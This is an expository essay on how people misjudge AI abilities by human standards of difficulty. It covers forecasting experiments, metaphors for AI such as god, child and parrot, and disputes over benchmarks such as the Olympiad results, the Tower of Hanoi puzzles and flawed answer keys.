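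Suppose the forecaster had instead seen the model solve a hard problem. A strong student does this 50 percent of the time and a weak student 10 percent, so the forecaster would put the odds at 5 to 1 that the model is strong. The forecast would rise to (5 × 80 + 1 × 60)/6, or about 77 percent. The forecaster would underestimate the model by 8 points after the easy failure and overestimate it by 7 after the hard success.

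Any single result can mislead, but most of this error comes from relying on human difficulty. Another forecaster might ignore difficulty and assume that the model solves either 80 or 60 percent of problems at every level. That forecaster would lower their estimate to 67 percent after any failure and raise it to 71 percent after any success.

The errors are much larger for easy and hard problems. After the model solves a hard problem, the forecaster who judges difficulty by human standards expects it to solve 97.5 percent of easy ones, and so might stop checking its answers to them, although 30 percent are wrong. After the model fails an easy problem, the same forecaster expects it to solve only 14 percent of hard ones, and so might not ask it about them.

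### From one answer to the next

People also have to guess whether skill in one subject carries over to another. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied these guesses with questions from 79 tasks, including mathematics, law, literature and puzzles. A participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and could then change the estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 judgements, 15 from each participant.

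For most pairs of questions chosen at random, people did not change their estimate. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to find pairs that would change people's minds, and used more of those. Given one pair that had changed people's beliefs and one that had not, BERT correctly identified the one that had about 81 percent of the time, so people's inferences followed a pattern.

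BERT predicted that people would change their beliefs in 46 percent of cases after a wrong answer and 32 percent after a right one. In one case, it predicted that a right answer to a basic question about colour would hardly affect what people expected on a complex chemistry question, but that a wrong answer would make them more doubtful. This agrees with Dreyfuss and Raux's result for failures on easy questions.

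Vafa and colleagues give a hypothetical example of how such inferences can make a better model worse to use. One model can do only arithmetic. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. Suppose a user works out the weaker model's limits and gives it only 10 arithmetic questions, all of which it gets right. The stronger model's user decides it can do all mathematics and gives it 10 questions of each of the three types. It gets 20 right and 10 wrong. If a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, the weaker model's user is better off.

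To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers scored eight models on how well people's beliefs matched each model's answers. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569 out of 1. They then counted each wrong answer 99 times as much as a right one, to represent someone who would use a model only if at least 99 percent sure of its answer. GPT-4 now had the worst score, 0.379, and Alpaca, a much smaller model, had the best, 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence.

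This evidence is weaker than it seems. The gap between the best and worst scores is only 0.013, and it comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions. The beliefs were BERT's estimates of what people would think, not those of people who had used these eight models. Because the score weights wrong answers so heavily, it mainly measures how much people doubt wrong answers and hardly depends on how many there are. By this measure, people would have given the wrong answers of both GPT-4 and Alpaca a little over a 60 percent chance of being right, though someone using GPT-4 would have seen fewer wrong answers.

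The individual failures are more convincing. People who saw Llama-2, a Meta model, correctly answer a question about income and saving became more confident that it could calculate (−8 × 1 × −1 + −5) + (−2 − −3 + 1 × −7). Llama-2 got this wrong; the correct answer is −3. It also tracked players swapping positions in one football puzzle but failed at an almost identical one.

Vafa and colleagues acknowledge other limits of the study. It treats all participants as one average person, and each participant saw only one answer before revising, whereas a regular user sees hundreds. People's expectations may also have changed since 2024 as they have become more familiar with AI.

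### Long explanations

People judge an answer partly by how it is written. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people in the United States to estimate the chance that a model's answers were right. Participants saw the question and the model's explanation, but not the model's confidence (the probability it assigned to its answer). The researchers chose many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models got only about 50 to 63 percent right.

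One measure of judgement is how often a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing would give 50 percent. The models' own confidence gave between 75 and 78 percent, but participants who read the models' usual explanations scored about 59 or 60 percent.

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, long explanations had a median of 115 words and short ones 34. Other responses had no explanation and gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it. Participants were most confident after long explanations and least confident when there was no explanation. But long explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones, and they scored 54 percent with long explanations and 57 percent with none.

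Some participants also answered the questions themselves after reading the model's response. They chose the model's answer 82 percent of the time, and their accuracy was slightly below the model's. Most of them did not know the subjects well, so they had little chance of finding an error in a long explanation. The result applies better to people reading a proof they cannot follow than to mathematicians, who can check a derivation line by line and may find a longer one more useful.

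*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) also found that people who evaluated models' answers relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations. In Scientific American's *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence*, the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi uses "epistemia" to mean an observer's inability to tell simulated knowledge from real knowledge. He warns that people are primed to trust fluent language, and the experiments on length support him. He also claims that a model cannot represent truth at all, which is harder to reconcile with Steyvers and colleagues' finding that the models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones much better than readers did. The models had useful information about their own reliability that their usual explanations did not convey.

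### Newer experiments

The results of studies from 2025 and 2026 are mixed. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) asked people to predict what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf. Their average predictions were much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose.

*How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) describes three experiments in which participants rated an AI system that looked for people near a railway. Participants rated the system about 30 points lower when it missed someone who was barely visible, and about 12 points lower still when it missed someone a human would easily have seen. People judged easy failures more harshly, but most of the drop in ratings came from failing at all. The harsher judgement may also be reasonable, since a railway that replaces a human driver with a machine would lose the driver's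 ability to see the people the machine misses.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) reports the closest test of the idea that failures on easy tasks put people off. An AI tool made errors on either easy or hard tasks, and participants then bid for the right to use it. The researchers expected lower bids after errors on easy tasks but found no significant difference. The difficulty of the failed tasks did affect how well participants expected the tool to perform, so the bidding method may have hidden some of the effect. The effect was concentrated among people who rarely read or watch anything about AI. This could mean that the mistake becomes less common as people hear more about AI's uneven abilities, but this finding comes from an exploratory analysis and needs a separate test.

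Researchers can make the same mistake. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) examines behavioural research that uses language models in place of human participants. It warns that when a model's answers resemble people's on one task, researchers may expect the resemblance to extend to related tasks, as it would between two groups of people.

### What corrects the mistake

The obvious remedy is to show people a long record of a model's successes and failures. Dreyfuss and Raux tried this in another experiment, in which participants assigned 60 problems one at a time to either a person or an AI system and saw after each one whether their choice had succeeded. Half the problems were easy and half were hard. People solved 78 percent of the easy ones and 23 percent of the hard ones, while the AI system solved 66 percent of each. At the end, participants assigned 10 more problems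 of each type.

The best choice was people for the easy problems and AI for the hard ones, which would give 7.8 + 6.6 = 14.4 correct answers on average. But when the AI system was named Morgan and had a human-looking logo, 34 percent of participants chose it for everything, even after 60 problems. That choice gives 13.2 correct answers, only 1.2 fewer than the best choice.

Dreyfuss and Raux explain why experience with AI may not be enough to correct people's predictions. Someone who thinks of mathematical ability as a single scale sees the AI system beat people on hard problems, concludes that it is the better mathematician, and gives it the easy problems too. Someone who starts with a low opinion of AI may never use it, and so never learn that the opinion is wrong. An earlier paper, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), also found that people expected an AI system's abilities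 to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they were not.

Changing how the AI was described helped more. For other participants, Dreyfuss and Raux called the same system a "black box" and removed every reference to a human. The share who chose it for everything fell from 34 to 15 percent, and the share who made the best choice rose from 55 to 73 percent. These groups had only 59 and 58 people. In an earlier pair of groups, with 309 people in total, the neutral description also lowered the share who chose AI for everything, but it did not raise the share who made the best choice. Dreyfuss and Raux think many of these earlier participants had not realised which problems were hard for people, so they told the later groups which problems were at grade-school level and which were at high-school level.

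The neutral description also lowered people's general expectations of the system. This accounts for part of the effect, but a clear difference remained after the researchers adjusted for participants' initial expectations.

Developers could also make a model's wording match its confidence. Steyvers and colleagues showed participants explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the model's actual confidence, and then analysed only the cases in which the two happened to match. In these cases, participants' estimates were closer to the model's real accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. However, no participant had used a model whose wording always matched its confidence. Participants' own answers did not improve, probably because people can know that an answer is doubtful without knowing the right one.

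Learning how models work may also help people predict what AI can do. In *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (2026), students trained a small language model. The share who attributed a model's wrong output to its training data rose from 13 percent before the lesson to 38 percent afterwards. Students also described the model as an intelligent agent less often. But better explanations don't necessarily lead to better predictions, because a student may know that errors come from gaps in the training data without knowing where the gaps are.

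*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) proposes a more direct way to test lessons about a model's patterns of failure, which is to measure whether people can predict the model's errors afterwards. Earlier work mostly measured how well a person and an AI system performed together, but that can improve for other reasons, for instance if the lesson makes people check everything.

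### Is human difficulty a sensible first guess?

Dreyfuss and Raux do not claim that their participants were irrational. A typical user does not know what a model was trained on, but can at least estimate how well people would do on a task. Someone who ignored how hard tasks are for people and learned about each type of task separately would avoid the systematic error, but might need so many examples that they would be slow to adopt a helpful tool.

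On the contest problems that Bao and colleagues studied, a problem's difficulty for people predicted its difficulty for models poorly, but better than chance. A forecaster who knew nothing else would therefore do better using human difficulty as a guide than ignoring it. Because some evidence supports it, a cautious first guess based on human difficulty hardly counts as anthropomorphism.

This is a reason to start from the guess, but many participants kept to it after seeing dozens of results that did not fit. The guess also works badly across different types of task. In *Artificial Effort* (2026), 23 models added numbers perfectly but had trouble counting the zeros in a grid, so anyone who expected them to count well because they could add would have been wrong.

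Whether the guess is good enough also depends on what someone does with it. Someone who underestimates a model on hard problems can try it on one and check the answer, which usually takes little effort. But people who assume a model must be reliable on easy problems because it can solve hard ones may stop checking its answers to the easy ones, and then they have no way to discover the mistake.

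## Gods, children and other descriptions of AI

Many participants in these experiments treated mathematical ability as a single quantity, and some of the words people use for AI imply the same. The words people choose show what they compare a model with, but not how it does mathematics. Two of the comparisons, with a child and with a god, seem like opposites.

### Children and students

Turing proposed his "child machine" in 1950 because he thought writing a program that simulated a child's mind, and then educating it, would be easier than writing one that simulated an adult's. People still use the comparison this way. Many Minds (2026), a podcast, mentions researchers who claim that AI systems "grow" and are entering their "adolescence".

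People also grade machines by age or schooling. A few months before the Riemann proof, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) put AI's results "at the level of PhD researchers" but rated the models far below experienced academic mathematicians. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who wrote that computers could fairly easily reach "adult level performance" at checkers but could hardly match "a one-year-old" at perception and movement. Children develop in the opposite order, learning to see and walk long before they can play checkers like an adult.

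A grade such as "PhD level" indicates roughly how hard a problem a model can solve. But it misleads readers who then assume the model can do everything else a doctoral student can, including simple tasks such as counting.

### Gods and algorithms

In April 2023 the investor Ian Hogarth published an essay in the Financial Times called *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*. Longreads (2023) quotes his warning that such AI could be "a force beyond our control or understanding" and might make the human race obsolete or destroy it. Hogarth used the term to predict how powerful a future general AI would be, not to react to anything a chatbot had done. He also wrote of "evangelists" who hope that God-like AI will solve humanity's biggest problems, so the term expressed hope as well as fear.

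Singler (2020) studied a more casual kind of religious language in *Blessed by the algorithm*. She collected 181 tweets containing the title phrase, posted between September 2014 and October 2019. Some came from people whose videos had found an audience, or whose music app had suggested good songs. The most popular tweet came from a Twitter executive who had heard a Lyft driver say the phrase about a good day's work.

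These people were talking about programs that rank posts and assign rides, not about language models. Many were joking, though Singler notes that there is no sharp line between parody, metaphor and literal belief. She suggests that the programs seemed to have a will of their own because drivers could not see how jobs were assigned, even though their income depended on it. A program can attract this kind of language because it is powerful and hidden, even if it is not cleverer than people.

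### A proof and a counting test in one week

Reactions to AI in late November 2026 were mixed. The day after Alpöge announced the Riemann proof, Romero (2026) called it "as historic as it gets" in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. On 27 November, Yates (2026) predicted in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that people would look back on the proof as the moment they realised "AI had overtaken humans" in arguably the hardest mental endeavour. Between the two articles, Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, whose name suggests the first year of school, and the best models still failed some of its elementary prompts.

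So within a week people ranked similar systems both above every mathematician and among the beginners. But they were different people writing about different tasks, and none of them used the words "god" or "child". Sometimes one writer makes both comparisons. In The Yale Review that June, Melanie Mitchell asked how a system that had outdone people at advanced mathematics could fail at "elementary-school-level problems". Sarkar (2025), in *Gluing Pizza, Eating Rocks, and Counting Rs in Strawberry*, describes AI as "at times sub-human, at times super-human, but altogether other". Sarkar thus ranks AI on a human scale while also denying that it belongs on one.

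People may switch between these descriptions because they have only themselves to compare a model with. If a model does something no mathematician could do, they place it above mathematicians, and the only thing there is something like a god. If it then fails at something any adult can do, they place it below adults, with children. Both descriptions assume the single-scale view, and both lead people to guess at abilities that nobody has tested. For example, they expect a godlike model to count correctly and don't expect a childlike one to prove theorems.

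This explanation is incomplete. People don't call a pocket calculator divine, even though it is better at arithmetic than anyone. Outdoing people probably leads to talk of gods only when the machine already seems to have a mind, and fluent language makes that much more likely. Singler's drivers also show that people can talk this way for other reasons.

The examples that circulate are also unrepresentative. Sarkar points out that people who ask a chatbot how many r's are in "strawberry" already know the answer and want a silly reply to share. Reports of success are selective too, because a model's failure to prove a conjecture is rarely news. A reader who follows AI through headlines and jokes will therefore see the extremes more often than someone who uses a model every day. Sarkar's argument applies less to Humanity's First Exam, which put the same prompts to every model and counted all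 the answers.

Some reactions to the proof did not compare the model with a person. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on the dangers of AI, who compared the proof to a company announcing that it had made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 percent, which is short of weapons grade. Whether or not the alarm is justified, the comparison is about where the process could lead and does not require ranking the model.

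### What Americans compared AI with

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked 12,933 people in the United States to complete the sentence "AI is like ..." and give a reason. Participants also answered questions about how much they trusted AI and whether they intended to use it. The researchers surveyed about 1,000 people a month for 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024, in samples that matched the population on gender, ethnicity, education and age. After removing answers that a chatbot seemed to have written, they had 11,790 metaphors. They grouped most of these into 20 types, first with software that measures similarity of meaning and then by hand.

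| Metaphor | Share of answers (percent) | Change over the period |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | 10 | No clear change |
| Brain | 10 | No clear change |
| Search engine | 9 | Fell |
| Assistant | 8 | Rose |
| Robot | 8 | Rose |
| Computer | 7 | Fell |
| Genie, wizard or fortune teller | 4 | No clear change |
| Child | 4 | Rose |
| Teacher | 3 | Rose |
| God | 1 | Rose |

Fewer than one answer in twenty described AI as a god or a child. Both descriptions became more common, but the increase for gods is uncertain because only about 12 answers a month used that description.

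The reasons people gave also don't fit the idea of a switch well. Those who chose a child mostly wrote about learning and growing, much as Turing had, and seldom treated the child as incompetent. One said that AI "needs to learn, but is happy to provide output". Comparisons with a child were more common among people under 38, and comparisons with a god among non-white participants, so the rise of both may come from different people rather than from individuals changing their minds.

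Cheng and colleagues also measured how human each metaphor made AI seem. For a metaphor such as "AI is a teacher", they used a language model to estimate the probability of "he", "she" and "it" in place of "AI". The score is log((P(he) + P(she))/P(it)), and a metaphor counts as humanlike if its score is above zero, meaning that "he" and "she" together are more likely than "it". The share of humanlike metaphors rose by 34 percent over the period. A similar automatic score for warmth rose by 41 percent, while one for competence fell by 8 percent.

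The scores for warmth and competence are crude because they depend on how close a sentence is in meaning to lists of warm and cold, or competent and incompetent, words. One participant's statement that AI was a computer predicting the next word with no understanding counted as warm, while "like an imaginary friend" counted as cold. Such errors matter less in an average over thousands of answers, but they are a reason not to rely on the exact percentages.

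People who compared AI with a god or a brain trusted it more and were more willing to use it, while those who compared it with a thief trusted it less and were less willing to use it. Age, gender, ethnicity and how often people used AI explained 12 percent of the variation in trust. Adding the metaphors and their scores raised this to 21 percent. For willingness to use AI, the figure rose from 10 to 18 percent. The study cannot show whether calling AI a god makes someone trust it or whether someone who already trusts it chooses a flattering comparison. Participants also gave a metaphor before answering the questions about trust, which may have influenced their answers.

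Each person gave one metaphor for AI in general, so the study does not show whether anyone switches from god to child when the task changes. This switch remains an observation that none of the studies discussed here has measured. The closest evidence is Dreyfuss and Raux's finding that hard successes and easy failures changed people's forecasts most, but their participants did not describe the system. A direct test would show people either a hard success or an easy failure by the same model, then ask them to complete Cheng's sentence.

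### A program called UNDERSTAND

Some comparisons are hard to notice because they are part of the technical vocabulary. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) criticised fellow researchers for naming parts of their programs after mental powers. He called these misleading names "wishful mnemonics". A researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND has assumed what the program was meant to demonstrate, and is likely to fool himself before anyone else. McDermott suggested calling the loop G0034 instead, and seeing whether the researcher could still convince anyone that it did some part of understanding.

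Mitchell found the same habit in descriptions of modern AI. AlphaGo's lead researcher said that in one match the program did not think it would win until towards the end. In McDermott's style, this would be "the program's estimate of its chances became high only towards the end", which gives the same information without the suspense. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) adds "hallucination", for a false statement made with seeming confidence, and "confused", for inconsistent answers. A model produces its true and false statements by the same process, but both words suggest a temporary lapse by someone who normally sees things as they are.

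A word borrowed from descriptions of people can become harmless. For example, nobody expects a computer's "memory" to fade with age. But "learning" was still misleading in 2021, when Mitchell objected that people can usually apply what they have learned in new settings, while programs often could not.

The field's name was a choice too. According to The Yale Review, John McCarthy pushed for "artificial intelligence" in the 1950s, while Herbert Simon and Allen Newell preferred "complex information processing". Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calls McCarthy's phrase a marketing term from the start, because he and his colleagues needed a label that would unite their projects and appeal to a funder. People would have been less likely to describe the technology as godlike if the field had taken Simon and Newell's name.

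Mitchell's essay in Science, *The metaphors of artificial intelligence* (2024), took up these questions again. According to *AI … Minding Our Language*, from Critical Studies of Education & Technology, she groups terms such as "neural network" and "machine learning" as metaphors of AI as a mind, and warns that people who accept them become more willing to give a machine human rights and roles, such as a counsellor's job. In an example from The Yale Review, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, defended training AI on books by asking whether it would be copyright infringement for him to read textbooks and create new knowledge. His defence depends on treating a model as a reader, and would not work if the model were compared to a library stocked with illegal copies.

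Metaphors can influence opinion without deciding it. LawAI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* describes a 2011 study in which some people read a description of crime as a "beast" and others as a "virus". The virus group gave more weight to responses modelled on public health, but most of them still preferred law and order.

### Parrots and autocomplete

Critics of AI have their own metaphors. "Stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means involving chance) comes from the title of a 2021 paper on the harms of language models. *Unsafe AI for Education* (2025) interviews Emily Bender, who helped coin the phrase. Cognitive Resonance's *In defense of stochastic parrots* argues that the phrase is accurate because models work by statistics and contain no conscious creature that means what they write. It also argues that the phrase need not be an insult. Other critics call a language model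 "autocomplete on steroids".

These phrases describe the output reasonably well, since a model does produce probable next words, but they explain little about how it produces them. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, used Texas as an intermediate step to reach "Austin", which was also a probable next word. The parrot comparison also leads people to expect the wrong limits, because a bird that repeats what it has heard could not prove a theorem that nobody had proved before.

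Calling a model a parrot can also be mechanistic chauvinism. A parrot's "hello" is no evidence that it understands greetings, so anyone who accepts the metaphor can discount every correct answer in advance. "Parrot" is also more final than "child", since children grow up. The Algorithmic Bridge's *On the Dangers of Overused AI Metaphors* complains that the parrot label now only signals which side a writer is on. It makes the same complaint about the opposing slogan, that human brains are just "prediction machines" too.

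### Aliens, ghosts and tools

Several writers have proposed descriptions of AI as neither a god nor a parrot. LawAI surveys 55 analogies for AI and argues that they can be more or less suitable for a purpose, but not wrong. For someone deciding when to trust a model's mathematics, a suitable description leads to the right expectations.

The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski wrote in 2023 that it was as if "a space alien suddenly appeared" and could talk to people in an eerily human way. This comparison has the advantage of not implying that AI ranks above or below people. But an alien would owe nothing to human culture, whereas language models learned from human writing, which is why they make some recognisably human mistakes and explain addition by the method taught in schools. Aliens in fiction also tend to have plans of their own, so the comparison can suggest that AI does too, a claim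 that needs separate evidence.

One of Cheng's participants compared AI with a ghost, which is there and can help but might not be good. A ghost at least has a human origin, which suits a system built from text that people left behind. But a ghost has one person's memories and wishes, while a model has learned from the writing of many people who disagreed with one another.

Cheng and colleagues suggest that "tool" may be more accurate than "genie" or "god". The word keeps people responsible for what they do with AI. But in mathematics it brings to mind a calculator, and calculators, unlike AI models, do not get easy sums wrong. A user who expects a model to behave like a calculator will check easy sums least, even though they are the easiest to check.

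Calling AI a "tool" also gives the credit to the person using it. *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 2026) attributes the proof to AI in its title and to an Anthropic employee using "an AI tool" in the line below. Neither wording fits, because both Alpöge and Claude contributed ideas to the proof. The choice could matter for money, since the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof. Its president, Martin Bridson, said that the rules dated from before AI and that the institute had not decided whether to pay.

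Mitchell is more sympathetic to the idea of AI as a "cultural technology", like writing, libraries or markets, through which people use what others have learned. In her 2025 TLS review of Christopher Summerfield's *These Strange New Minds*, she notes that it would be strange to say the Library of Congress "knows" more than any person alive. This comparison makes a model's enormous range less awe-inspiring. But a library holds only the proofs people have put in it, so the comparison fails for new results, as the comparison with a parrot does.

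Making Science Public's *Metaphors in AI and genomics* (2026) mentions a newer description of AI agents as "aeroplanes of the mind". This metaphor suits the idea that AI and people have different strengths and weaknesses. An aeroplane can outfly any bird but cannot land on a branch, and nobody takes that inability as a sign that it is a young bird. But Windows on Theory's *Metaphors for AI, and why I don’t like them* (2023) advises treating every metaphor with some scepticism and distrusting any argument that AI will certainly do something because it is "just like" something else.

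### When human terms work

Giving up human terms altogether would often make it harder to predict what a system will do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called using these terms for prediction the intentional stance. Someone playing against a chess computer could in principle predict its moves from the physics of its circuits or by working through its program, but it is far easier to assume that the computer wants to win, knows the rules and will choose a sensible move. Dennett thought that if such predictions are reliable, there is no further question of whether the system really has beliefs and goals.

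Summerfield defends using words such as "think" for AI with a similar "Duck Test": if something swims and quacks like a duck, people should assume it probably is one. Mitchell replies that people are easily fooled. In the 1960s the chatbot Eliza filled in templates such as "Tell me more about X", and many who chatted with it believed it understood them deeply.

Dennett's standard is stricter than a first impression because it requires predictions that come true. Someone who believed that Eliza understood a problem would expect it to answer a question about the problem, which it could not do. A current model can often explain a step in a proof, answer an objection and repair a mistake, so describing it as trying to close a gap in the argument helps predict what it will do next.

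Attributing beliefs and wishes to a model to predict its behaviour, which Dennett called taking the intentional stance, is a much smaller claim than calling it a child or a god. Those labels imply many other abilities. The intentional stance is also poor at predicting models' odd failures. One can reasonably infer that a person who understands prime numbers can count letters, but the same inference is unreliable for a model. In such cases Dennett recommended predicting from how the system is built. Knowing that models process text as tokens is a better reason to double-check a model's count of the r's in "strawberry" than any belief or wish one could attribute to it.

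## How human yardsticks affect tests of ability and estimates of risk

Researchers also compare AI with people when they test it. They give models exams meant for students, mark the answers against an expert's solutions, or measure a task by how long it takes a professional. These standards make scores easy to understand, but a score may imply things about a person that it doesn't imply about a model.

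### The Olympiad gold medals

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which high-school students attempt six very hard problems. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that unreleased models had solved five of that year's six, enough for an unofficial gold medal.

A teenager who wins a medal in a mathematics contest can almost certainly count blocks and read a diagram, and will probably learn university mathematics quickly. The contest doesn't test these abilities, but teachers can assume them from the medal because they go together in people. They may not go together in a model, so each needs its own test.

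Mathematicians also disputed the narrower claim that the models had matched the medallists. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, Emily Riehl points out that AI systems often write several solutions and submit the one they rate highest. She compares this to students who work separately and hand in only the best answer. For example, if each of five students independently has a 40 percent chance of solving a problem, there is a 92 percent chance that at least one of them will solve it (1 − 0.6⁵ = 0.92). Gregor Dolinar, the Olympiad's president, said the organisers could not validate the companies' methods, including how much computing power they used and whether people had helped.

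These objections are good reasons not to say that the models won the same contest as the students. They matter less to someone who only wants a proof, as long as the system can pick out the right attempt at a reasonable cost. The results were also an advance, since none of the five already public models that the website MathArena tested on the same problems produced a completely correct solution. The unreleased models may have been better, made more attempts, or both.

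Another reason Riehl wasn't worried was that research problems can take years instead of hours. She quoted the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who arrived at Cambridge with a gold medal and "was in no position to help" the researchers there. Her own experience with chatbots supported this, as they tended to be right about standard topics but subtly wrong at the frontier of research. Every model she asked made the same mistake about her field.

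This was a fair description of the models of mid-2025, but a poor guide to how soon they would improve. A medallist needs years to learn what is already known before doing research, while a model has trained on much of it before it sees an Olympiad problem. Sixteen months after the medals, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which would have surprised anyone who expected models to develop at the pace of a gifted student. Riehl's other advice, to accept AI proofs only if software can verify them, did not depend on how a student develops, and the Riemann proof met that condition.

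### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, published a month before the Olympiad results, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) drew a much gloomier conclusion from puzzles. They gave four puzzles to models that reason at length, and could make each puzzle larger without changing its rules. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so eight disks take at least 255.

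The models solved small towers but failed almost completely from about seven or eight disks. Near that point they also wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the solution procedure made no real difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed reasoning that generalises beyond a certain complexity. Some critics of AI took the paper as proof that the models could not reason at all.

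*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply that Claude Opus largely wrote, blamed the design of the tests. Lawsen's best objection concerned a puzzle in which actors and their agents cross a river, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is present. If the boat holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. Shojaee and colleagues had set such unsolvable puzzles and counted every answer as a failure. They removed these puzzles from the revised paper, but replied that most of the models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings.

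*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) repeated the river puzzle with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable versions. The model reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat for four, but did worst with four or five pairs and a boat for three. The larger puzzle is easier because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others over one pair at a time. This takes 197 crossings but hardly any planning, so the length of a solution is a poor measure of difficulty.

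Lawsen also argued that the models had stopped because the lists of moves were too long. He estimated that a model with a limit of 64,000 tokens had room for about 12 disks, so Shojaee and colleagues dropped the larger towers. But the models failed at eight disks, where the answer needs only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged this and suggested that the models stopped early because they misjudged their own limits. The errors do not fit that explanation, because the first illegal move in an eight-disk puzzle typically came at around move 40. Gemini also failed at around eight disks when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for only a few moves at a time. The length limit therefore explains the failures on the largest towers but not the original collapse.

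Finally, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and they nearly always succeeded. He ran few trials, and the program is a standard textbook exercise that the models had probably seen. Still, the result suggests that they knew the method and had trouble carrying it out. Shojaee and colleagues replied that a teacher who sets an exam on integration would not let students use software, because the aim is to test their understanding. This is a sensible way to examine people, because doing a procedure by hand and understanding it usually go together in them. The puzzles were partly meant to find out whether the two also go together in a model.

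Performance can collapse suddenly even if the solver is reasoning. Suppose someone who knows the method gets each move right 99 percent of the time.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of finishing without a mistake (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73 |
| 6 | 63 | 53 |
| 7 | 127 | 28 |
| 8 | 255 | 8 |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6 |

A bored clerk who wrote out the moves without looking at a tower might produce the same figures, and nobody would conclude that the clerk could not reason. The Apple paper did not test any people under these conditions. A constant rate of slips cannot explain all the results, though, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past move 100 with 10 disks but went wrong before move 50 with 12.

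The same arithmetic weakens the argument of a later study of nine puzzles. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) assume that a system with genuine reasoning would get worse gradually as puzzles get harder, so they treat a sharp drop as a sign of shallow pattern matching. But the formula behind the table, which they also give, produces a sharp drop for any solver that sometimes makes mistakes. Their results are more useful than this interpretation. GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro still failed at the higher levels of several puzzles, but often later than weaker models did.

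Some models from 2025 could already follow much longer procedures. According to *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps of a simple task in one go, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They asked a small model for one move at a time and repeated each request until one answer led the others by a set number of votes. If the model is right 99 percent of the time and its errors are independent, a wrong move would win by four votes about once in 96 million steps. The whole solution would then contain no errors about 99 percent of the time.

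Meyerson and colleagues recommend giving AI agents tiny tasks like this instead of roles modelled on human jobs. But voting on each step works only if the model usually gets that step right. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) found that o4-mini and GPT-5.2 were wrong more than half the time on a few moves of a puzzle with checkers, so more votes only confirmed the mistake. Different models mostly had trouble with different moves. o4-mini had failed with more than 11 checkers of each colour, but it solved the puzzle with 13 when it was made to predict several moves ahead. The models did have trouble with long procedures, which matters to anyone who leaves a model to work unchecked. But a failure that depends so much on how people divide up the task is poor evidence that the model cannot reason.

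### When the answer key is wrong

Most tests rely on an answer key that people wrote, which can contain mistakes. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from researchers in many areas of theoretical physics. A world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less. One problem requires adapting a published black hole calculation from five dimensions to four, which took one of the original authors about a day.

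GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and run programs, got 49 of the 50 final answers right at an average cost of under $3. Its initial score was lower because several other answers did not match the key. When the researchers went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions, and each corrected solution agreed with Astra's. The first marking had measured how often the model agreed with the experts, which measures accuracy only if the experts are right.

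This problem grows as models improve. Suppose an answer key is wrong on 6 of 100 questions, and a model never gives the same wrong answer as the key. A model that is right half the time will have about 53 answers marked wrong, and only about 3 of those will actually be correct. A model that is right 98 percent of the time will have about 8 marked wrong, and about 6 of those will be correct. Researchers who study the second model's "errors" to learn how it thinks will mostly be studying mistakes in the key.

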